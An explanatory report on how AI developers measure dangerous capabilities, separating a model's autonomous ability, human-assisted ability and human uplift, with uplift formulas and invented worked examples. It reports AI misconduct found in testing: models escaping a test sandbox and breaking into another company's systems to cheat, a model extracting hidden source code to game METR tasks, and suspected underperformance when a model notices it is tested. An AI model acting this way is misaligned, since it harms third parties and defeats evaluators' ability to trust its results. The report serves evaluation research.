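# Autonomous capability, human-assisted capability and human uplift in AI evaluation reports

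## How evaluation results become threshold decisions

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. The tests concentrate on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. If one of these reports said "the model can carry out expert-level attacks", it could mean that the model does the whole attack alone once someone instructs it. It could also mean that an expert does the attack with the model, steering it and correcting its mistakes, or that a novice with no training in the field can now manage an attack that was out of reach before.

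Autonomous capability is what a model, with its tools, achieves on a task when no person steps in after the instruction. Human-assisted capability is what a person, usually an expert in such tests, and a model achieve together. Human uplift is how much more a group of people achieves with the model than the same kind of people achieve without it.

A model's autonomous capability, human-assisted capability and human uplift can differ. A skilled attacker who would have succeeded without the model gets little uplift from it, even if the joint result is impressive. A model that fails alone because it gets stuck at one step may be very useful to someone who can get past that step.

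Some developers word their findings precisely enough to make clear that they apply to the model alone. OpenAI reported that the stronger models in its GPT-5.6 family could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. This finding does not establish how far a skilled attacker would get with those pieces, so it is not general reassurance.

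### The vocabulary of the reports

Developers usually publish such findings in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. The name and format vary. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is called a "model card" in its own introduction. Google split the material for Gemini 4 Argon into a model card of 14 pages and a safety and security report of 217, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, alongside the models, but it also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. An Anthropic card therefore mostly records how a new model changes an assessment that the company made elsewhere, and readers need both documents for the full argument.

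A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI sets thresholds named High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. A model's system card then reports how the model compares with those thresholds.

Nobody can check directly whether a model would help someone release a pathogen, so testers use proxies, which are safe or inexpensive tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. How closely a proxy matches that ability varies a good deal. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which a model has to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI calls this a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which could lead to dangerous research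 that is hard to foresee. Linking the score to the harm therefore takes two inferences, either of which could be wrong.

Anthropic plans to retire a proxy test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. The automatic grading can fail some approaches that might be valid and pass some that would not function.

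A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. For one biological design task, Anthropic gave each model a graphics processor, standard scientific software, two hours of tool use and an allowance of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A different allowance could have produced a different score. A result reported for "the model" is therefore, strictly, a result for the model together with its scaffold.

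Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries or training. For the August release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and its tests of everyday safety behaviour at the lowest settings, where most use takes place. Calling the capability results an upper bound is optimistic, because testers can record only the ability they manage to elicit. Anthropic acknowledges that eliciting a model's full scientific usefulness is error-prone even for researchers with long experience of language models.

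A model may also score lower because it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects that this happened with OpenAI's newer flagship model. Its scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks this explanation best fits the mixed data, though they do not prove it. Even so, a low score is weak evidence of low ability until such an explanation is ruled out.

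Refusals cause a more ordinary version of the same problem, because a tester can't learn what a model knows if it declines to answer. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, but in practice this doesn't remove every refusal. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It came from an earlier stage of training, and Anthropic suspects that it showed some weaknesses in judgement more strongly than the released model does, which modestly lowers the company's confidence in its conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the helpful-only variant in one of its tests as having "reduced safety training" rather than none.

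A score's meaning depends on details like these, and outside reviewers look for them. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the scaffold, the use of helpful-only versions and the baselines among a test's methodological details. A baseline is the performance against which testers compare a result, such as that of human experts or of people with internet access only.

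### From threat scenario to safeguard

A developer goes from a threat scenario to a decision about safeguards in six steps. It first describes the scenario, specifying who causes what harm and how a model would help. It then sets a threshold based on that scenario, chooses tests that bear on the threshold, and runs them. People judge whether the scores, with whatever else they know, put the model over the threshold, and their judgement determines the safeguards. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an example framework for developers that follows much the same order. It covers identifying risks, setting risk tiers, analysis, a decision on acceptable risk, and safeguards.

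The Mythos 5.1 card shows each step from test results to safeguards for one threshold, CB-1. A model crosses CB-1 if it gives significant help to people with basic technical training who try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The tests include two long virology tasks that the model works through with tools. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic judged that the model may cross CB-1, wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, and applied the safeguards as though it does. The safeguards are filters that check conversations in real time, control over who gets exemptions from those filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

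The scenario and the threshold concern human uplift for people with modest training, but the virology tasks measure what the model does by itself. To get from the 0.87 to the judgement, someone has to argue that a model that performs this well alone would also help a student who works with it, which the score does not establish. Anthropic does not base the judgement only on these tasks, and its cautious wording is appropriate given this gap. Even so, a reader who sees only the threshold and the score could easily mistake the score for a measurement of uplift.

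Thresholds in a single policy can also concern different quantities. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, concerns human-assisted capability, specifically whether a well-resourced team with the model could do without rare specialists. Its threshold for AI research depends on whether models could replace its research staff or have dramatically sped up progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's Critical level for cyber involves finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". Evidence that nearly settles whether a model meets one of these thresholds may be nearly irrelevant to another.

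Some scores also matter more than others to a threshold decision. Testers distinguish results that rule an ability in from results that rule it out, and many tests can only rule it out. Anthropic calls its biological design task an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". A model that fails it probably lacks the wider ability, while a pass gives testers a reason to investigate further. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Recent Claude models have beaten the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, groups biological tests under the High or Critical threshold that they help to assess and puts the rest under "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results OpenAI meant to count towards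 each threshold.

Judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold vary in strength. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, which meant that it lacked reassuring evidence. It later made a positive finding that Astra met the threshold. Anthropic's practice of conservatively treating a model as having an ability is a decision about precautions, and it leaves open whether the model has that ability. All three kinds of judgement may lead to the same safeguards, and a summary can easily describe them all as "the model reached the threshold".

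Cards also leave the factual question open for a practical reason. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic may spend less time on whether a given model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it gives outsiders less information about what the model can do. Mowshowitz made a related complaint that Google's safety report often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

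### The forms of evidence

Four kinds of evidence recur in these reports:

- Automated tests: software sets the model questions or tasks and scores the output, and no person takes part.
- Expert red teaming: specialists probe a model for harmful help and rate what they get from it.
- Controlled trials with people: researchers compare people who have the model with similar people who lack it.
- Staff surveys: a developer's employees report what the model does for them in their own work.

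Two kinds of automated tests need to be treated separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for developers, uses "static" evaluations, which assess knowledge through questions and answers. A high score on these does not show that a model can finish a long task. Tests in which the model uses tools over many steps come closer to measuring autonomous capability.

Red teaming mostly produces evidence about what experts achieve with a model, but the results are often described in terms of human uplift. Anthropic's specialists gave Mythos 5.1 an "uplift" rating from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The rating is an expert's opinion of how good the help was. Its name is confusing because it involves no comparison with a group working without the model, so it does not measure human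 uplift as defined above.

A controlled trial does measure that difference, but it is slow and costly. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. The most direct evidence on uplift is therefore among the first that developers cut when they need to save time or money.

When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, it gave the most weight to its employees' experience of using the model in daily work before release. Such experience covers weeks of real, messy tasks and can reveal things that no benchmark captures. However, it comes from people skilled both in the field and in using models, and without a comparison group it is a poor guide to how much faster anyone works.

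### Whom the safeguards have to stop

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares causing a given harm to climbing a ladder. Everyone who might cause the harm already has some of the rungs, such as training, money, materials or access, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model can bring a state laboratory within reach of its goal but barely help a novice. Musheno concludes that a safeguard should protect the particular barrier that AI is weakening, and that this barrier depends on who is trying to cause the harm.

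If the worry is uplift to novices, safeguards have to apply to every ordinary user, because the people to stop are numerous and mostly unknown to the developer. Anthropic's newer pair of models works this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has the strong biology and cyber safeguards that make general release possible. Its filters block most biology research tasks and high-risk security tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Barriers outside the model also help. Musheno wants wider screening of synthetic DNA orders because a novice with good instructions still needs materials.

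Broad filters also stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber filters would block some harmless requests. In early testing, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

Experts already know what a filter on textbook knowledge would withhold, and many have good professional reasons for their questions. A developer worried about misuse by experts has to check who users are and what their work is for, and keep monitoring them after approval. Anthropic gives organisations access to Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI approves users of its less restricted models for a particular field and purpose, and continues to monitor them and limit the most dangerous kinds of help.

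With autonomous capability, users no longer need skill, since anyone with access can give the instruction, and developers must also guard against the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the test. Guarding against this takes containment, restrictions on tools and network access, and monitoring of what the model does, since checks on customers would not have prevented it. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6.2 cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the models during legitimate work.

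A developer that misreads its own evaluation results can put safeguards in the wrong place. For example, a report might use "expert-level attacks" to describe what the model did alone. If the people responsible for safeguards think the phrase means that novices have become more dangerous, they may tighten the filters on public users and leave the company's own test network open.

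## Three quantities and how they are calculated

A tester who wants to know all three quantities for a task needs up to five scores. The simplest case is a task that each attempt either passes or fails, so that a score is the percentage of attempts that succeed:

- A is the score of the model alone.
- N is the score of novices without the model.
- NAI is the score of novices with the model.
- E is the score of experts without the model.
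- EAI is the score of experts with the model.

Autonomous capability is A, the model's performance on its own. Human-assisted capability is the performance of people using the model, which is EAI for experts and NAI for novices. Each of these is a level that a tester can measure by itself. Human uplift is the change from N to NAI for novices, or from E to EAI for experts, so a tester also needs results from people who did the task without the model. Suppose experts succeed 70% of the time with a model. Their uplift is 10 percentage points if they would have succeeded 60% of the time without it, and minus 10 if they would have succeeded 80% of the time.

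Developers often compare a model's own score (A) with that of human experts (E). The experts work without the model, so the comparison gives no direct information about what anyone would gain from using it. It is easy to mistake for uplift because both involve a human baseline.

A study of an unreleased Amazon model reached different conclusions about human-assisted capability and human uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with at most some undergraduate training in the field wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, either with the model or with internet search only. Specialists rated at least 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level in each of the four domains, above the study's threshold of 10%. The model made enough difference to count as "material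 uplift" only in the radiological domain. The first result uses only the model-assisted plans, while the second also uses the plans written without the model.

The people without the model must also be comparable in other respects. Some of Gupta and colleagues' participants planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Nobody revised for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra day's work. The study limits this problem by also requiring a difference between separate groups who planned from scratch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such studies, has a glossary entry on the confusing use of "baseline". Researchers use the word both for participants' own earlier scores and for a control group, but earlier scores cannot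 replace a randomised control group as evidence of cause.

The same paper documents how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". RAND, a research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's score from one version to the next, which is a difference between two values of A and involves no people. The paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", since "uplift" suggests improvement before anyone has measured it. Human uplift as defined in this report can be zero or negative.

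"With the model" is also ambiguous, because people who have access to a model may not use it. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without access to a model and 15% of the time with it, but only half of those with access use the model. If the non-users still succeed 5% of the time, the users must succeed 25% of the time. Access then raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on average, and use raises it by 20. The first figure suits questions about releasing a model to everyone, while the second is closer to what a determined attacker would gain.

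### The three-condition design

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that any study of harmful uplift include at least three conditions:

1. People alone do the tasks without AI, but with web search, documentation and the other resources they would normally have.
2. The AI alone does the same tasks.
3. People and AI together do the tasks, through the interface that people would have in real use.

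Comparing the third condition with the first gives the uplift. People in the first condition have their ordinary resources because removing them would lower the baseline and make the model look more useful than it is. A researcher needs the AI-alone condition to tell whether people contributed any judgement of their own, because a good joint result may be only the model's output "relayed through a human".

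Running this design once with novices and once with experts gives all five scores, since both groups share the same AI-alone score. Studies tend to leave out at least one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports four of the five for some of its biology tests, but has no score for experts using models.

Most experiments on people working with AI omit the AI-alone condition, even though it is the only one that needs no participants. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all on ordinary tasks rather than harmful ones, and only 171 of the results came with a score for the AI alone. Even when a study includes this condition, if the model alone gets one attempt while people can question it for hours, a gap between A and NAI may reflect the extra time rather than anything the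 people added.

### Uplift and synergy as ratios

Vaccaro, Song and their co-authors express uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Human uplift, U, is HAI / H, where H is the score of people alone and HAI is the score of people and AI together. For novices, this is NAI / N. A value of 1 means the model made no difference, a value of 5 means people scored five times as high with it, and a value below 1 means they did worse with it.

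They also give a synergy ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, A)

The term max(H, A) is the higher of two scores, the people's alone and the model's alone. U measures whether access to the model makes a group of people more capable. S measures whether people and the model do better together than either does alone, and it is above 1 only if they do. If A is greater than H and S is below 1, leaving the task to the model would have given the best result.

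The distinction comes from research on ordinary work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) separates "human augmentation", where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from "synergy", where they do better than either alone. It discusses an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. U is 69/55, or 1.25, and S is 69/73, or 0.95. In identifying birds in photographs, the scores were 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for both, so U and S are both 90/81, or 1.11. The AI improved people's scores more on the reviews, but the pair did better than either alone only on the birds.

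Uplift without synergy is also the average result across many studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. These figures are differences in scores, measured relative to how widely the scores are spread, so converting them into U, which is a ratio, requires the original scores. A gain of half a standard deviation could take a group from 50 to 55 on one test, a U of 1.1, and from 5 to 10 on another, a U of 2. The 0.35 average is less reliable than the 0.53 average because it uses only the 171 results that included the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest.

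Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set two separate conditions for synergy. The final decision must be right more often than the person's own judgement, and more often than the AI's. Meeting both is the same as having an S above 1, but an S of 0.95 means only that the pair failed at least one condition. Comparing the pair with each separately shows that, on the hotel reviews, it did worse than the AI but much better than the people.

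### Three invented models

In this invented example, without a model, novices succeed at a task 5% of the time and experts 60% of the time. A tester then measures how often three models, X, Y and Z, succeed alone and with each group.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (A) | **40%** | 10% | 5% |
| Novices with the model (NAI) | 15% | 30% | 6% |
| Experts with the model (EAI) | 70% | 65% | **90%** |
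| Novice uplift, as a difference (NAI − N) | 10 points | **25 points** | 1 point |
| Novice uplift, as a ratio (NAI / N) | 3.0 | **6.0** | 1.2 |
| Novice synergy (NAI / max(N, A)) | 0.38 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Expert uplift, as a difference (EAI − E) | 10 points | 5 points | 30 points |
| Expert uplift, as a ratio (EAI / E) | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Expert synergy (EAI / max(E, A)) | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.5 |

X has the highest autonomous capability, Y gives novices the most uplift, and Z has the highest human-assisted capability with experts. A headline writer could truthfully call any of the three the most capable model. A developer should examine X most closely if the concern is a model acting alone, Y if it is untrained attackers, and Z if it is skilled teams.

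The numbers have plausible explanations. X could be a system that works well on its own but is hard for a beginner to direct. Y could be a system that gives patient explanations but loses track of long tasks. Z might be a specialised tool that is useless to anyone who doesn't know what to ask it for.

X alone passes 40 attempts in 100 and novices using X pass 15, so their synergy ratio is 0.38. If both face the same tasks, X alone would have passed at least 25 attempts in 100 that the novices failed with its help. The novices may have asked for the wrong thing, misunderstood a good answer or overruled it.

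Experts with Z are in the opposite position. Working separately, the experts and Z would between them pass at most 65 attempts in 100, even if their successes never overlapped. Together they pass 90, so at least 25 of those are successes that neither would have managed alone. Campagner and colleagues mainly analyse yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has a disease. If the person and the AI agree on such a question, their shared answer is normally the final one, so the pair can be right only if at least one of them was right. Z's gain has to come from sharing the work rather than from choosing well between two finished answers. For instance, the expert might plan the task while Z carries out the steps that the expert finds hardest.

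Research on human-AI teams has often missed gains on tasks that people and AI can perform together but neither can perform alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis left out studies of such tasks. A misuse assessment most needs to measure people and AI together on these tasks, because low scores for each alone would look reassuring.

### What a ratio leaves out

Model Y has a U of 6 for novices because it raises their success rate from 5% to 30%. A model that raised their success rate from 0.1% to 0.6% would also have a U of 6, though novices would still fail in 994 of 1,000 attempts. A reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell these cases apart.

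The ratio also has a ceiling, which depends on the baseline. For experts with a baseline success rate of 60%, U can't exceed 1.67, because their success rate can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. This may make sense for novices with a low baseline. But if a developer also used it as an alarm threshold for experts on this task, no model could reach it, even one that made them succeed every time.

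Gupta and colleagues use a difference instead of a ratio. They count uplift as material only if a score rises by at least 10% of its scale's range and the rise is statistically significant in both of their comparisons. Ignoring significance, and assuming a scale from 0 to 100%, X and Y pass this test for novices, and X and Z pass it for experts. Among these results, only Y with novices passes the ratio test, which requires a U of at least 5. The model that takes novices from 0.1% to 0.6% also passes the ratio test, but its rise of 0.5 percentage points is far below the 10 that the difference test requires. Both rules are defensible, but a developer should choose between them before seeing the results.

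When effects are compared as ratios, their ranking can depend on whether successes or failures are counted. Y multiplies novices' success rate by 6, from 5% to 30%, while Z multiplies experts' by 1.5, from 60% to 90%. Counting failures reverses the ranking, because Z cuts experts' failure rate by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%, while Y cuts novices' only from 95% to 70%. The differences in percentage points are the same whether successes or failures are counted, 25 for Y and 30 for Z.

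Vaccaro, Song and their co-authors favour the ratio partly because it has no units, which they argue lets researchers compare studies that use accuracy, speed or a subjective quality score. This claim is too strong, because a ratio is only meaningful if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. If graders score plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If they number the same scale from 1 to 11, the same plans average 3 and 5, and U is 1.67. Guessing causes a similar problem. If half of the hotel reviews were fake, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. People alone, at 55%, would then be 5 points better than chance, and people with AI, at 69%, would be 19 points better, a ratio of 3.8 rather than 1.25.

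The ratio is undefined if nobody succeeds without the model, because N is then zero. Vaccaro, Song and their co-authors treat U as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag". They reason that it calls for the closest scrutiny because a person who could not do the task at all now can. This is sensible as a warning, but it gives every such case the same value, whether the model raises novices' success rate from 0% to 1% or from 0% to 90%. If nobody succeeds with the model either, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which provides no information.

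A measured zero may not be a true zero either. Suppose none of 20 novices succeeds without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it. U is infinite, although the groups differ by only one success. If the true success rate without the model were 14%, a group of 20 would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no successes. The flag therefore requires a large enough group, or separate reasons to believe that unaided novices cannot do the task.

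*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT standard for reporting medical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for outcomes that either happen or don't. Relative effects tend to vary less between groups with different baselines, but readers overinterpret them if the outcome is rare. Unaided novices very rarely succeed at difficult and dangerous tasks, so the same risk applies to relative measures of uplift.

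### Hard cases

A novice could copy the task into model X and submit whatever it returns. Under this rule, which Campagner and colleagues call "Full Automation", the AI always makes the final decision. The novice's score with the model then equals the model's own score, so NAI is 40%, U is 8 and S is exactly 1. This novice does much better than the novices in the table, who score 15%.

This case counts as human uplift if uplift means what people achieve with the model, but not if it means what they can do themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a reason to doubt that it counts, since a study cannot claim to have shown better human capability if scores rise without any real gain in human skill. Without the model, this novice would again score 5%. For an assessment of misuse, though, achievement is the better test, because an attacker's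 lack of understanding does not make the victim any safer. The case therefore counts as human uplift, and the AI-alone condition shows that the uplift comes entirely from the model's autonomous capability.

A person can complete a task by passing on a model's answer only if the answer is the whole task. A model can write a plan, but somebody still has to carry out any laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks, says that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while expertise and physical execution still hold them back. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. A novice with access to the model might match its score on planning but hardly improve at physical work.

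If an expert writes a goal for a model and starts it, and nobody intervenes after that, the result counts as autonomous capability under the definition used here. The expert may still have contributed a lot, since a well-chosen goal can contain much of the solution. A tester can check this by giving the model an instruction written by a novice and measuring how far the score falls. If it falls a long way, A describes what the model does with an expert's instruction but poorly predicts what it would do with a novice's.

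Suppose instead that the expert starts X five times and picks out a successful run the next morning. If X succeeds 40% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. An expert who can recognise success has more than doubled the score without helping with the work. That result is human-assisted capability, because a person made a choice that affected the outcome. If software did the checking and choosing, it would be part of the scaffold and the result would be autonomous capability. A developer can easily replace the expert with software on tasks that have a reliable automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

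Expert uplift is the easiest quantity for reports to mislabel, because it can be confused with novice uplift, which is also called "uplift", and with human-assisted capability, which is also measured with experts. Experts score 70% with X and 60% without it, so their uplift is 10 points. With Z, their uplift is 30 points, while novices gain only 1. A developer that reported "uplift of 30 points" for Z without naming the group would alarm people who worry about novices, and one that reported only the novice figure would hide the model's most serious effect.

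X adds 10 points for both groups, but the ratio is 3 for novices and 1.17 for experts. The larger ratio doesn't make the novices' gain more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* applies this reasoning to states and groups with similar resources. Their relative uplift may be smaller because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

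## What a model does alone

An autonomous test starts with a written instruction, for example to recover hidden text from a vulnerable server. The scaffold gives the model a command line and other tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of time or tokens. A program then scores the outcome, in this example by checking whether the submitted text matches the hidden text. Testers repeat the run several times, and the share of successful runs is the model's own score, A.

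METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, from February 2025, tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 83 tasks in areas such as programming, cyberattacks and AI research. The tasks take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours, and each run had a limit of 2 million tokens and 10 hours. At every turn the model wrote a plan, proposed six commands and rated each of them twice. The scaffold, which is software, then ran the command with the highest average rating. No person chose the commands, so the result measures autonomous capability.

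METR designed all of these tasks to be easier than committing real cybercrime autonomously or automating AI research, so failing them is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than passing them is evidence that it has one.

### The human as yardstick

People affect the results of these tests even when nobody helps the model, because testers use human performance to describe how hard the tasks are. A person who does the task separately, or estimates how long it would take a human, provides a comparison for the model's result. The result is human-assisted capability only if a person, called an operator, works with the model during the attempt.

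METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. DeepSeek-V3 had a 50% horizon of about 30 minutes, but neither it nor any model METR compared with it had an 80% horizon longer than 20 minutes.

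The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals did the tasks separately and took no part in the model's attempts. The test included no novices, so the result isn't evidence that a novice could now do two hours of expert work with the model's help.

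The human baseline can also involve AI. METR barred the people it timed on its general tasks from using language models, but allowed the experts on its AI research tasks to use them. A model's score on the research tasks therefore compares it with people who may have had AI assistance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, describes a task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sets out four levels for cyber tasks: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically need more than ten. AISI applies these levels to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025.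 A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

"Expert-level" in that result describes the task. The 73% doesn't show that the model works well for experts or that it turns novices into experts, because AISI tested neither. AISI lists human uplift studies as a separate method.

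AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of those tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

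Both organisations are running out of tasks that are hard enough. Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours, but it still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

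### Where people still enter

Even when nobody intervenes after the model receives its instruction, people do a lot of work before and after the run, and some of it can change what the score means.

| What people do | Is the result still autonomous? | What a report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Yes, for the work after that choice | The instruction, and any access that testers supplied |
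| Build the scaffold | Yes, unless it contains solutions to the test tasks | The tools, the budget, and the tasks on which testers tuned it |
| Give hints | Yes if the hints are in the instruction, no if they come during the run | Every hint, and the score without it |
| Restart failed runs | Yes, if the fault lay outside the model and the new run starts afresh | The number of restarts, the reasons, and the score if discarded runs count as failures |
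| Pick the best attempt | Only if software picks | The number of attempts, who or what picked, and the success rate per attempt |
| Check the output | Yes, if nothing from the check goes back to the model | The rules for rejecting a result, and how much the rejections change the score |

Finding a victim and a way in can be a substantial part of a real attack. If testers supply both, the model may still carry out the remaining steps alone, but the result supports a claim about those steps only. It also provides no evidence that the model would attack anyone without an instruction.

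A scaffold contains its builders' skill, but anyone who has the software can use it without their help. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3, which did better with a more complicated one. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40% over a minimal one. Testers could keep adjusting a scaffold until it contained the answers to particular tasks, so METR adjusts its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks before the scored runs.

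The instructions for an autonomous test can include hints. In one variant of AISI's biological design test, testers told the model which database entries to retrieve. In a harder variant, the model had to work this out. Both variants test autonomous capability, but they measure different abilities. If a person makes even one remark to the model during a run, such as "try the other server", the result counts as human-assisted capability.

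Testers often have legitimate reasons to restart a run, as when METR's test software breaks or a task turns out to need repair. But when METR tested DeepSeek-V3, METR ignored every run that ended in a server error, and it acknowledged that careless actions by the model may have caused some of those errors. Suppose a model succeeds in four runs, fails in four and crashes the server in two. Its score is 50% if testers drop the crashes and 40% if they count them as failures.

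Testers also need to reset the environment between attempts, because an attempt that starts from an earlier one's progress is a continuation of it. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used the progress that a different model had already made against the same target.

METR's AI research tests show how much a model's score can depend on picking its best attempt. A model's two-hour score was the best of four 30-minute runs, and longer budgets allowed more runs. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours, or 32 runs, to roughly match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in one hour. METR left out a task on which models often did well by guessing lucky numbers, because taking the best of many runs would have rewarded luck. Software picked the best run, so these scores are autonomous. In real research there may be no automatic score, and a person would then have to judge the attempts.

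Reviewing a run after it ends doesn't help the model, but it can greatly change the published figure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to the trade publication eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how well the model did the tasks as METR set them. It could still understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without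 cheating.

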